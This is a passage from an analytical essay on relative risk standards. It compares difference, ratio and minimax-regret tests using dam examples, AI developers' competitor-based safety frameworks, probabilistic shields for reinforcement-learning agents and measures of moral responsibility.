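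With any comparator, if every risk score may be wrong by up to e, the assessor should lower the cap by 2e, because the errors in the reply's and the fallback's scores can add up. For a dam with a tolerance of ε = 0.001 and an error of up to e = 0.0003 in each risk estimate, only a measured excess risk of 0.0004 or less is sure to be within the tolerance.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, compare an AI system with the process it will replace. They do this because the correct answers needed to score either one are often unavailable, sometimes because outcomes take years to emerge. They note that these answers are especially likely to be missing for old systems that people deem safe by convention. In such cases nobody has measured how far the old system's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk. A new system that matches the old one makes nothing worse, but if the old one caused avoidable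 deaths, the new one may too.

### Competitors as the comparator

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines for measuring the marginal risk of a new AI model, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk and is generally a sensible measure, but they have serious doubts about using competitors as the baseline.

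As of October 2025, at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. Under Meta's framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Microsoft's framework measured the uplift a model gives beyond tools already available, including open models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's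 risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

Anthropic's version of May 2025 had a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't promise to follow those recommendations alone, but it commits to keeping in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

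Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, but this description leaves out the clause that Williams and colleagues quote. The company also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but critics wanted an obligation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first.

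These clauses are justified by the same argument as subtracting V. A company can't remove the risk from a rival's model by restricting its own, and if anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from a rival, strict safeguards cost money and achieve little. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Williams and colleagues reply that the extra risk is often larger than it looks. A company has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and it may struggle to judge even its own. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Even with perfect information, a second model leaves total misuse risk unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using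 both. Accidents depend on the number of users, so another unsafe chatbot will probably harm more people. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Releasing the second therefore adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, nearly ten times a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points.

These are objections to careless measurement, and a company that calculated R properly would avoid them all. A different problem is that the baseline changes.

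### Drift

Suppose two firms each have a model with a risk of 0.001, and the standard lets each firm exceed the other's current risk by up to 0.001. Firm A moves to a model with a risk of 0.002. Firm B may then move to 0.003, and A to 0.004. After a hundred such moves, the latest model has a risk of 0.101, and every move has met the standard. The first move would have failed if V had been fixed at 0 with the same tolerance.

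*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Williams and colleagues share this concern, and also worry that a single reckless firm could suddenly raise the baseline for everybody.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would stop the slow rise in risk if both firms followed that rule and could measure each other's risk exactly, because neither could then exceed the other's level. But if each overestimates the other's risk by 0.002 and stays 0.001 below its estimate, each move ends 0.001 above the rival's true level, and risk rises again at the old rate.

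A baseline tied to a fixed date doesn't change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Anthropic's current policy uses a fixed date in at least one place. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote suggests judging this as if the best AI models were those of 2023. Eventually, though, no firm can bring back the world a fixed baseline describes, so the baseline is more useful for measuring how far total risk has risen than for deciding what one firm should do now.

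### One firm's minimum and the joint minimum

Two firms can each have zero excess risk and together cause all the harm, even when the baseline is fixed and perfectly measured. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if one or both firms release their models, and 0 if neither does.

| | Firm B releases | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A releases | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Firm A withholds | 0.2 | 0 |

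If B releases, A faces a risk of 0.2 whatever it does. V for A is therefore 0.2, and releasing has an excess of 0. The same is true of B if A releases, so both firms meet the standard even with ε = 0. But if the list of achievable policies includes joint policies, both firms withholding is one of them, so V is 0 and the pair's excess when both release is 0.2.

A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post attacking the concept, gives a milder version of this, in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If one developer drops out, the risk is still 0.96, so each developer's excess is 0.032. The three excesses add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

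Some courts have already faced cases with this structure. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

The right minimum depends on whose decision the standard judges. A regulator with authority over both firms should use the joint minimum, because it can make both withhold their models. A firm with no influence over the other can fairly use its individual minimum, but it should also report the joint minimum. Otherwise, both firms would report an excess of zero, and the public would not learn that a 20% chance of catastrophe was avoidable.

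Timing helps to some extent. If A releases while B is still withholding, A's excess is 0.2, so A fails and only B can pass by releasing later. A firm that wants to go first may claim that its rival was about to release anyway. With ε = 0.001, it would have to be at least 99.5% sure of that, since at 99% its expected excess is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. An assessor should also ask why the rival is so likely to release. If the rival would release only because it expects this firm to, the firm could lower V by credibly promising to withhold as long as its rival does, so that promise should count as one of its achievable policies.

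## Choosing a difference or a ratio, and what each does at zero

Suppose the regulator of the three dams replaces her difference test with a ratio test and sets c at 1.2, so a policy may be up to 20% riskier than the safest one. Evacuation is again not an option, so V is 0.0040 at Site A, 0 at Site B and 0.3000 at Site C.

| Site | Ratio test: highest R allowed (1.2V) | Policies that pass | Difference test: highest R allowed (V + 0.001) | Policies that pass |
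|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0048 | full, partial | 0.0050 | full, partial |
| B | 0 | full | 0.0010 | full, partial, hold |
| C | 0.3600 | full, partial, hold | 0.3010 | full, partial |

The tests agree only at Site A. At Site B, the ratio test rejects partial release, which would cause a deadly flood about once in 5,000 seasons. At Site C, it accepts holding the water, which would cause one extra deadly season in every 25. The regulator would be allowing an increase in risk at Site C 200 times as large as the one it forbids at Site B.

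### How the two tests change with V

The ratio test permits an excess of (c − 1)V, which equals ε when V = ε/(c − 1). With c = 1.2 and ε = 0.001, that happens at V = 0.005. Site A is close to this point, so the tests agree there. The ratio test is stricter than the difference test when V is lower and laxer when V is higher. Once V reaches 1/c, which is five in six for c = 1.2, cV is 1 and every policy passes, including one that is certain to cause a drowning.

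When V = 0, the difference test becomes the threshold test R ≤ ε, while the ratio test becomes R = 0. A larger c doesn't change this, because any multiple of zero is zero. If V is zero but no policy reaches it, as with the endless list of ever safer actions, every policy fails the ratio test.

The best argument for the ratio test is that the same value of c can be used for harms of very different likelihood. Suppose the harm event is a crash on a single flight, and V is 1 in 10 million. The regulator could reuse c = 1.2 from the dams, but not the tolerance of 0.001, which would pass an airline about 10,000 times as dangerous as the safest one.

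Despite this convenience, the ratio test seems hard to justify to the residents of places like Site C. An extra 0.04 of risk causes as many deadly seasons there as it would anywhere else, and the test allows it only because the residents were already in great danger.

### Shields built on each test

Computer scientists have built both tests into shields, the programs that overrule an automated agent's more dangerous actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define a version based on the ratio, which later work calls the multiplicative δ-shield. In each state, they calculate a risk for every action: the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can achieve after taking it. The smallest of these risks is V for that state. The shield allows an action if

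δ × (lowest achievable risk after the action) ≤ V

where δ is between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by δ gives the ratio test with c = 1/δ, so a δ of 5/6 corresponds to c = 1.2. When δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and when δ is 0 it allows everything. A larger δ therefore makes the shield stricter, whereas a larger ε makes the difference test laxer. It is easy to get this backwards, especially since Jansen and colleagues introduce δ as a threshold on how much an action may increase the risk.

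The δ-shield uses a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could leave the agent with no permitted action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has a move and the lowest achievable risk stays the same. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, because it assessed risk only ten steps ahead and the ghosts could still surround the player.

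Jansen and colleagues limit how far the shield looks ahead partly because the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1. When it is 1, V is 1, every action has a risk of 1, and neither a ratio nor a difference can distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. Either kind of standard therefore needs a harm event with a time limit, such as a deadly flood this season.

The additive version of the shield applies the difference test to each action:

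lowest achievable risk after the action ≤ V + κ

where κ plays the part of ε. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule as a fallback. Their shield normally allows any action after which the agent can keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 0.05. If no action qualifies, it allows those within κ = 0.01 of the safest. The fallback operates only when V is above 0.05, so a ratio test with c = 1.2 would permit an excess of more than 0.01 in every such case, and the permitted excess would grow as the situation got worse. A difference is the better choice for an emergency rule.

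It still depends on the estimate of V. The agents in these experiments learn the probabilities by acting, while the shield uses the worst case consistent with the data. In a simulation where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the shield relied mostly on the fallback, and 8.3% of flights under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 7.3% for an agent with no shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered data on it, which made that route look safer than others the agent had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route. A ratio test based on the same estimates would also have favoured the familiar route.

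### The two shields when V is zero

Heck and colleagues compared both δ-shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids, and a battery-powered device that has to serve requests. In each environment they tested a greedy, a timid and a random agent at three safety thresholds, for 36 combinations in total. V was zero in every environment.

As the formula predicts, the multiplicative shield allowed no risky choice in any of them, just like a classical shield, which forbids all avoidable risk. In the corridor, the greedy agent had a 12.5% chance of disaster without a shield, so it already met the loosest threshold of 20%. The shield still blocked 98% of its choices.

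Adjusting δ can't fix this. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ slightly whenever the agent stops making progress, which is sensible when V is positive. But when V is zero, a δ of 0.1 blocks the same actions as a δ of 0.9, and a δ of 0 blocks nothing.

The additive shield can allow some risk when V is zero, but it was hard to tune. In 12 of the 36 combinations it blocked almost nothing, and in 10 others it was as strict as the classical shield. It broke the safety threshold in 12 combinations, which can happen because it applies its tolerance anew at each step without limiting the total. In the battery environment, the greedy agent had a 48% risk with or without the additive shield, even when the threshold was 1%.

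The additive shield sometimes did well. With the timid agent on the smaller drone grid and a threshold of 20%, it allowed every choice, and the total risk was 1.4%. The multiplicative shield blocked 45% of that agent's choices, and the best of Heck and colleagues' own guaranteed-safe shields blocked about 15%.

These environments show only how the multiplicative shield behaves at zero. Heck and colleagues cover higher values of V in a proof that uses two tiny models. The first has the same problem as Site B: V is 0 and the most dangerous policy only just meets the safety threshold, so every policy is acceptable, but the shield blocks the risky one for any δ above 0. The second has the same problem as Site C, because V is equal to the threshold. If V and the threshold are both 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the shield allows an action with a risk of about 0.28.

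### Assuming that some policy never fails

The strictness of the ratio test at zero would matter less if a policy with no risk always existed. One approach to training AI systems to avoid catastrophes assumes that there is such a policy, one that never behaves catastrophically whatever its environment does.

This assumption makes a simple training procedure possible. Before each real episode, the trainers search simulated environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If they find one, they penalise the agent for it and search again. If the agent is a competent learner, the search will eventually find no catastrophes, because at least one policy causes none in any of these environments. The trainers don't have to choose an ε or estimate V, and they can state their goal without a trade-off, as the best performance among policies that are never catastrophic.

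Now suppose the lowest achievable risk is really 0.000001 per episode. The trainers want the best-performing policy that is never catastrophic, but no such policy exists. If they search exhaustively, they will find a catastrophe for every policy and training will never end. If they stop after 3,000 clean simulated episodes, training will probably end, but only because 3,000 episodes have about a 0.3% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million risk.

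Mistaking a very small lowest achievable risk, V, for zero hardly affects the difference test. If V is 0.000001 and ε = 0.001, the mistake lowers the limit by a thousandth of the tolerance. But in the ratio test with c = 1.2, it lowers the limit from 0.0000012 to 0, so every policy fails, including the safest.

The trainers could make the assumption more plausible by defining the harm event more narrowly. A judge might call an episode catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. A crash involving a boxed-in car would then not count, and a policy with zero risk could well exist. If the judge looks only at outcomes, a hostile enough environment can produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does.

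The narrower definition is reasonable, but it relies on the judge to exclude unavoidable risk, instead of subtracting it in the formula. R is then only the probability of a culpable catastrophe.

### Why testing can't show that a risk is zero

Even if a policy with no risk exists, clean test results can't prove that a given policy is the one. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no harm events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

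p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.001, and after a million it is about 0.000003. It never reaches zero.

The 3,000 trials are enough for the difference test with ε = 0.001. V can't be negative, so the excess R − V is at most R, and a policy whose risk is at most 0.001 passes. The assessor doesn't have to estimate V, but she needs trials that resemble real use.

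The same trials can't establish that a policy passes the ratio test, because they are consistent with a V of zero, which would make the limit zero too. The assessor would need evidence that V is above some positive number, and clean trials never provide that.

Suppose she somehow knows that V is 0.000001. To show that a policy's risk is at most 1.2 times that, she needs about 2.5 million trials without a catastrophe. But even the safest policy has only about an 8% chance of achieving that. If she allows some catastrophes in the trials, she will typically need about 80 million trials, with about 80 catastrophes among them, before she can pass the safest policy with the same confidence. She might be able to run that many trials in a simulator, but not with real dams.

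A zero therefore has to come from an argument about how the system works. For example, an empty reservoir can't flood a town. Brorholt and colleagues make a similar argument possible by assuming that the agent knows which states each action can lead to, though not how likely each one is. If the agent can always choose actions that cannot lead to a bad state, V is zero, and showing this requires no trials. However, the conclusion depends on the list of possible transitions being complete. If the engineers at Site B forgot about a second reservoir upstream, the risk of full release was not zero.

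### Two repairs

One way to fix the ratio test at zero is to add a tolerance to it:

R ≤ cV + ε

This mixed bound permits an excess of (c − 1)V + ε, which is the sum of what the two tests permit separately. Another option is to compare the chances of avoiding harm instead of the chances of suffering it:

(1 − R)/(1 − V) ≥ 1 − η

Here η is the largest fraction of the best achievable chance of safety that a policy may give up. This survival-ratio test therefore permits an excess of up to η(1 − V). The next table gives the excess each test permits at the three sites, with c = 1.2 and ε = η = 0.001.

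| Test | Permitted excess | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | ε | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Ratio | (c − 1)V | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0600 |
| Mixed bound | (c − 1)V + ε | 0.0018 | 0.0010 | 0.0610 |
| Survival ratio | η(1 − V) | 0.000996 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |

The mixed bound solves the problem at Site B, where all three policies now pass. It makes the problem at Site C slightly worse, because holding the water already passed the ratio test and the limit is now higher. The regulator can fix that by lowering c to 1.01, which reduces the permitted excess at C to 0.004. Holding the water then fails, and the mixed bound gives the same result as the difference test for every policy at every site.

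One reason for the regulator to include c is that errors in a flood model often grow with the risk it is used to estimate. Suppose one team of engineers estimates V at Site C as 0.300 and another estimates the risk of full release as 0.303. Full release is the safest policy available, but the 1% gap between the estimates makes it fail the difference test. It passes the mixed bound with c = 1.01. The same allowance would also pass a policy that really does add 0.003, so the regulator should prefer to have one team estimate both numbers with the same model.

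The survival ratio also gives the same verdicts as the difference test at all three dams. At Site C, holding the water has a survival ratio of 0.66/0.70, or about 0.943, and fails. The two tests are identical at V = 0 and nearly identical for small V, but they can disagree when harm is likely.

If 90% of patients die in an operation by the best available surgical team and 95% die with a second team, the ratio of the risks is about 1.06, so the second team passes the ratio test with c = 1.2. But the second team saves half as many patients, a survival ratio of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The difference in risk is 0.05, which fails a tolerance of 0.001 but passes one of 0.1.

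The slides by Plaut and colleagues contain the same idea, since they define regret as a difference of logarithms. When the regret is positive, it is the negative logarithm of the survival ratio, with a mentor replacing the safest policy in that ratio.

As V approaches 1, however, the survival ratio becomes almost impossible to use. At V = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the permitted excess is one in a million, and an assessor would need about a billion trials to reduce the standard error of her estimate of R to that size. At V = 1 the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the test cannot be applied. The difference test can still be applied, but every policy passes it because none can be worse than certain disaster.

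### Which form for which purpose

A regulator deciding which policies to permit should normally use the difference test, because a given ε allows the same amount of extra harm at every dam. She will have to choose a new ε for each kind of harm, but she should be deciding openly how much of each harm to accept anyway.

The ratio test is more useful for assigning blame after a disaster. If every flood that would happen under full release would also happen under the operators' policy, then the probability that a flood that has occurred was caused by their choice is (R − V)/R. For any policy that passes the ratio test, this is at most 1 − 1/c, or one in six when c is 1.2.

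If Site C floods while the operators are holding the water, there is about a 12% chance that they caused the flood. If Site B floods under partial release, the operators certainly caused it, because full release would have prevented it. The ratio test's strictness at zero is therefore correct for a court deciding who should pay. Dwork's privacy guarantee has the same strictness for a similar reason. An outcome that is impossible without a person's data must stay impossible when she contributes it.

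The survival ratio suits rescue and emergency medicine, where harm is likely and the aim is to preserve the remaining chance of survival. The mixed bound, with c close to 1, is a reasonable compromise for a regulator who can't get V and R from the same model.

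## Placing the worst case when the circumstances are unknown

Until now each policy has had a single risk, because the regulator's flood model gave a probability for everything the operators didn't control. But she may have no basis for assigning probabilities to some circumstances, such as whether a saboteur will attack the dam this season or what the owners of another dam upstream will do. She can still list the possibilities, called scenarios. In a scenario s, a policy π has a definite risk R(π, s), and the lowest achievable risk V(s) is the smallest R(π, s) among the available policies.

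The regulator needs one number to compare with ε. She can calculate the excess risk within each scenario and take the largest result:

largest excess of π = max over s of [R(π, s) − V(s)]

Or she can find each policy's risk in its own worst scenario, and subtract the smallest such risk that any policy has:

excess of the worst case of π = max over s of R(π, s) − min over π′ of [max over s of R(π′, s)]

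Both formulas subtract an unavoidable risk and take a worst case, but in different orders. As a result, a policy can have an excess of 0 under one formula and almost 1 under the other.

### Wald, Savage and a short proof

The second formula comes from the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied decisions without probabilities in 1945 and 1950. His rule is to choose the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest. If the loss is the probability of the harm event, the excess of the worst case is 0 for a policy that follows the rule.

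Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, according to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), suggested a different rule. An action's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any action would have had in that scenario. Savage's minimax-regret rule chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest. An action's greatest regret is the largest excess. Wald and Savage were both looking for the best action, but a safety standard has to pass or fail every action, so adding a tolerance to their formulas adapts them to that purpose.

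The excess of the worst case never exceeds the largest excess. To prove this, let s* be the scenario in which π is most dangerous. Every policy's worst-scenario risk is at least its risk in s*, which is at least V(s*). The smallest worst-scenario risk is therefore at least V(s*) too, and

excess of the worst case ≤ R(π, s*) − V(s*) ≤ largest excess

With the same ε, any policy that passes on the largest excess therefore also passes on the excess of the worst case.

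At least one policy always passes the test on the excess of the worst case, because the policy with the smallest worst-scenario risk has an excess of 0. Possibly no policy passes the stricter test, on the largest excess, because a different policy may achieve V(s) in each scenario and no single policy may come close to V(s) in all of them.

If V(s) is 0 in every scenario, the largest excess is the policy's worst-case risk, and the difference test again becomes a fixed limit of ε. This condition only requires each scenario to have a safe policy, which can differ from one scenario to another.

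Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which are equivalent only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable result, V(s), is the same in every scenario. Even then, the rules only have to rank policies the same way. The two excesses differ by the same amount for every policy, and that amount may be large enough for a policy to pass one test and fail the other.

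### A scenario in which nothing helps

Suppose careful operators inspect their dam every week and careless ones don't. The inspections matter a great deal in an ordinary season, but if an earthquake destroys the dam, the town floods whatever the operators have done.

| Policy | Ordinary season | Earthquake | Excess of the worst case | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
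| Careless | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.39 |

Both policies have a worst-scenario risk of 1, so the excess of the worst case is 0 for both, and the careless operators pass even with ε = 0. Their largest excess is 0.39, which is the risk that carelessness adds in an ordinary season. The earthquake adds nothing to the largest excess because nobody can lower the risk in that scenario.

Wald's rule would prefer the careless operators if their habits happened to reduce the risk in an earthquake to 0.999. Their worst case would then be 0.001 better than the careful operators', although their risk in ordinary seasons would still be 0.39 higher. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, think it unreasonable to let a tiny improvement in one disastrous scenario decide the choice, and say that planners like minimax regret partly because it avoids this.

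They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where every cost was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under Wald's rule and 0.329 under Savage's. A planner who knew the probabilities and minimised the average cost would do only slightly better, at 0.325. Because the costs were independent, the gap between Wald's and Savage's rules should be wider in problems like the earthquake, where one scenario is terrible for everybody.

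Savage also objected, in a passage Manski quotes, that Wald's rule can imply that "no amount of relevant experimentation" should change what somebody does. Suppose an established treatment kills 10% of patients, and a new one has an unknown death rate anywhere between 0 and 1. Always using the old treatment has a risk of 0.1 in every scenario. Any rule that would switch after a good enough trial has a higher risk in some scenario, because a treatment that kills half its patients could still do well in a trial by chance. Wald's rule therefore keeps the old treatment even if a thousand trial patients all survive the new one.

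A standard with a tolerance is less extreme but has the same bias. Doctors who ignore the trial always pass, because their excess of the worst case is 0. Their largest excess is 0.1, because the new treatment might never kill anyone. Doctors who use whichever treatment had the lower death rate in the trial can bring their largest excess below any positive ε if the trial is big enough. Manski reports that in common kinds of trial the minimax-regret rule is close to choosing the treatment that did best.

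Operators can cheat a test based on the excess of the worst case by adding a scenario like the earthquake, in which nothing helps, so that every policy passes. This doesn't work with the largest excess, which a new scenario can raise but never lower. But an opponent of a policy can raise it by inventing a far-fetched scenario in which the policy does badly.

Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner is choosing n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice, provided that the choice is unique and the costs have a fairly simple shape. If operators only have to decide how far to open a spillway, at most two scenarios determine the choice, even if the regulator has listed fifty. Planners use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities, but Anderson and Zachary warn that they often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios.

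Scenarios can also include other people's decisions. If the AI firm in the earlier two-firm example treats its rival's conduct as a scenario, releasing its model has an excess of the worst case of 0 but a largest excess of 0.2, which occurs if the rival withholds its model.

### When every choice is a gamble

The largest excess also gives a bad result in a variant of the earlier dam example. One of the dam's two gates has a hidden crack, but this time the operators have no idea which one, and opening the cracked gate causes a deadly flood with probability 0.6.

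| Policy | Right gate cracked | Left gate cracked | Excess of the worst case | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left gate | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Open the right gate | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

V is 0 in both scenarios because one of the gates is always safe to open. Each policy's largest excess is therefore 0.6, which is above any reasonable ε, although both policies pass if the standard is applied to the excess of the worst case.

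The operators can do better by tossing a coin to choose which gate to open. They then have an even chance of opening the cracked one, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in both scenarios, and the largest excess falls to 0.3. Any other odds would be worse, because favouring one gate raises the risk if that gate is cracked.

This works only if the scenario is fixed before they toss the coin. If a saboteur can watch the toss and then damage the gate they are about to open, the risk is 0.6 again. An assessor also has to judge the policy as it stood before the toss, because once the coin has landed, the operators are opening either the left gate or the right one, and the largest excess of either is 0.6.

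Counting the coin toss as an available policy also changes the other test. The smallest worst-scenario risk falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the excess of the worst case for opening a gate without tossing a coin is now 0.3, and that policy fails. The writer of the standard therefore needs to say whether randomised policies count. It would be odd to fail operators for not tossing a coin if the law requires them to give reasons for their choice.

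The operators mainly need information. If they can send the diver down first, the largest excess falls from 0.6 to 0.01. When both gates fail the test, the operators have good reason to look for a policy like this. If there isn't one, they still have to open a gate today, and the failure doesn't help them choose which.

The section on achievable policies excluded policies that depend on already knowing the answer, but using the largest excess partly reintroduces them. The operators can open the left gate, but they can't choose it for being sound, because they don't know which gate is sound. V(s) is the risk they could have achieved by luck or with knowledge they didn't have.

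### A rejected option that changes the order

Adding a third policy can also change how two others rank by largest excess. Suppose the list contains only policies a and b until an engineer proposes c.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Largest excess without c | Largest excess with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0 | (not listed) | 0.6 |

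Without c, V is 0 in scenario 1 and 0.2 in scenario 2. The largest excess is 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so a is better. Adding c to the list lowers V to 0 in scenario 2, which raises the excess of both a and b there by 0.2. The largest excess of a rises to 0.5, while that of b stays at 0.4 because it occurs in scenario 1. Adding c therefore makes b better than a, even though c has the worst score of the three and nobody would choose it.

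The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954. In a passage Manski quotes, he felt that under a reasonable criterion an "undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Wald's rule satisfies it. The worst-scenario risks of a and b are 0.5 and 0.4 whatever else is on the list, so the rule always ranks b above a. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that a worst-case rule can therefore rank all the options in a single order of preference, while a regret rule only gives a choice from a particular list.

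Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own intuition, as Manski points out, though some later theorists, such as Ken Binmore, have agreed with him. Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that obeying an axiom of this kind doesn't by itself make a decision rule good or bad, and that the context matters. Manski replies that we should ask what harm the violation does. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. When minimax regret selects a single action, no other action dominates it, so choosing it does not forgo a gain in one scenario that was available without a loss in another.

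Also, only some new options can change the order. The economist Jörg Stoye replaced Chernoff's condition with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this condition, a new option can't affect the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. For example, a policy d with risks of 0.1 and 0.3 would leave the figures for a and b unchanged, because it isn't the safest in either scenario. Policy d would beat both, with a largest excess of 0.1, but that is not an objection to minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) adds that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people switch to a product because a shop has put a clearly inferior version beside it.

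Chernoff's objection seems weaker for a safety standard than for choice in general, because I-told-you-so reasoning is part of a safety standard's purpose. A relative standard is supposed to measure how much risk was avoidable, and policy c shows that all the risk in scenario 2 was. It would be strange if this had no effect on the assessment of policy a, which has a risk of 0.5 there.

The practical objection is more serious, because somebody may add c on purpose. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds another option with suitable costs. Britain's National Grid uses minimax-regret analysis to decide which network projects to start each year, and competing firms may propose the projects in such a process. In one of their examples, a planner who considers projects X, Y and Z selects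 only Y, but selects both X and Y if Z isn't available. The firm behind Z could therefore prevent the firm behind X from winning a contract by submitting a bid that had no chance of being selected.

Risk standards are somewhat harder to manipulate because the proof sometimes needs a new option with a negative cost, and a risk can't be negative. Once V(s) is 0 in every scenario, as it already is for the list of a, b and c, adding a policy can't change the largest excess of the existing policies.

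Comparing policies two at a time by their largest excess risk can also produce a circular ranking. For example, three policies might have risks of (0, 0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0) in three scenarios. The first policy's risk exceeds the second's by at most 0.3, while the second's exceeds the first's by as much as 0.5, so the first ranks higher. By the same margin, the second ranks above the third, and the third above the first. A regulator who uses the largest excess should therefore assess the whole list at once and publish the list with the result.

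If she wants to keep both regret and Chernoff's condition, she needs probabilities. Anderson and Zachary assume that more regret never makes an option look better. They prove that, with at least three options, any continuous regret-based rule that satisfies the condition amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. With probabilities, c doesn't affect the order of a and b. Policy a is safer than b if the probability of scenario 1 is above 3/7, and more dangerous if it is below.

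### Three measures of responsibility

Heitzig and Hiller faced the same choice in their work on moral responsibility, which uses climate change as its main example. Three of their measures correspond closely to the tests above, although they don't propose a safety standard. They checked each measure against a list of conditions that a good measure might satisfy.

In Heitzig and Hiller's model, a scenario specifies everything that has no probability, including what other people do and, if the agent can't tell, which situation the agent is really in. They distinguish backward responsibility, which is blame for what an agent has done, from forward responsibility, which is how much depends on the agent's next choice. The formulas below give the blame for a single choice, and an agent's total blame is the sum over all the agent's choices.

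Their variant 2, the minimax measure, is the excess of the worst case for a single choice. Let μ be the smallest worst-scenario risk that the agent can still achieve. The blame for an action a is

μ after a − μ before a

Variant 3, the risk-taking measure, is the largest excess. It uses the lowest achievable risk within each scenario:

ϱ(a) = max over s of [V(s) after a − V(s) before a]

Variant 4, the negligence measure, subtracts the smallest ϱ that any available action has:

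ϱ(a) − min over a′ of ϱ(a′)

The next table puts the conditions on which the three measures differ, or which all three fail, into plain words.

| Condition | Minimax | Risk-taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somebody else may cause it anyway" is no excuse | fails | holds | holds |
| An agent always has some way to avoid blame | holds | fails | holds |
| Somebody is to blame for every avoidable harm | fails | holds | fails |
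| More ignorance never lowers forward responsibility | fails | holds | fails |
| A larger group is never less responsible | fails | fails | fails |
| Merging two successive decisions changes nothing | holds | fails | fails |
| Forward responsibility never exceeds the possible blame | holds | fails | holds |

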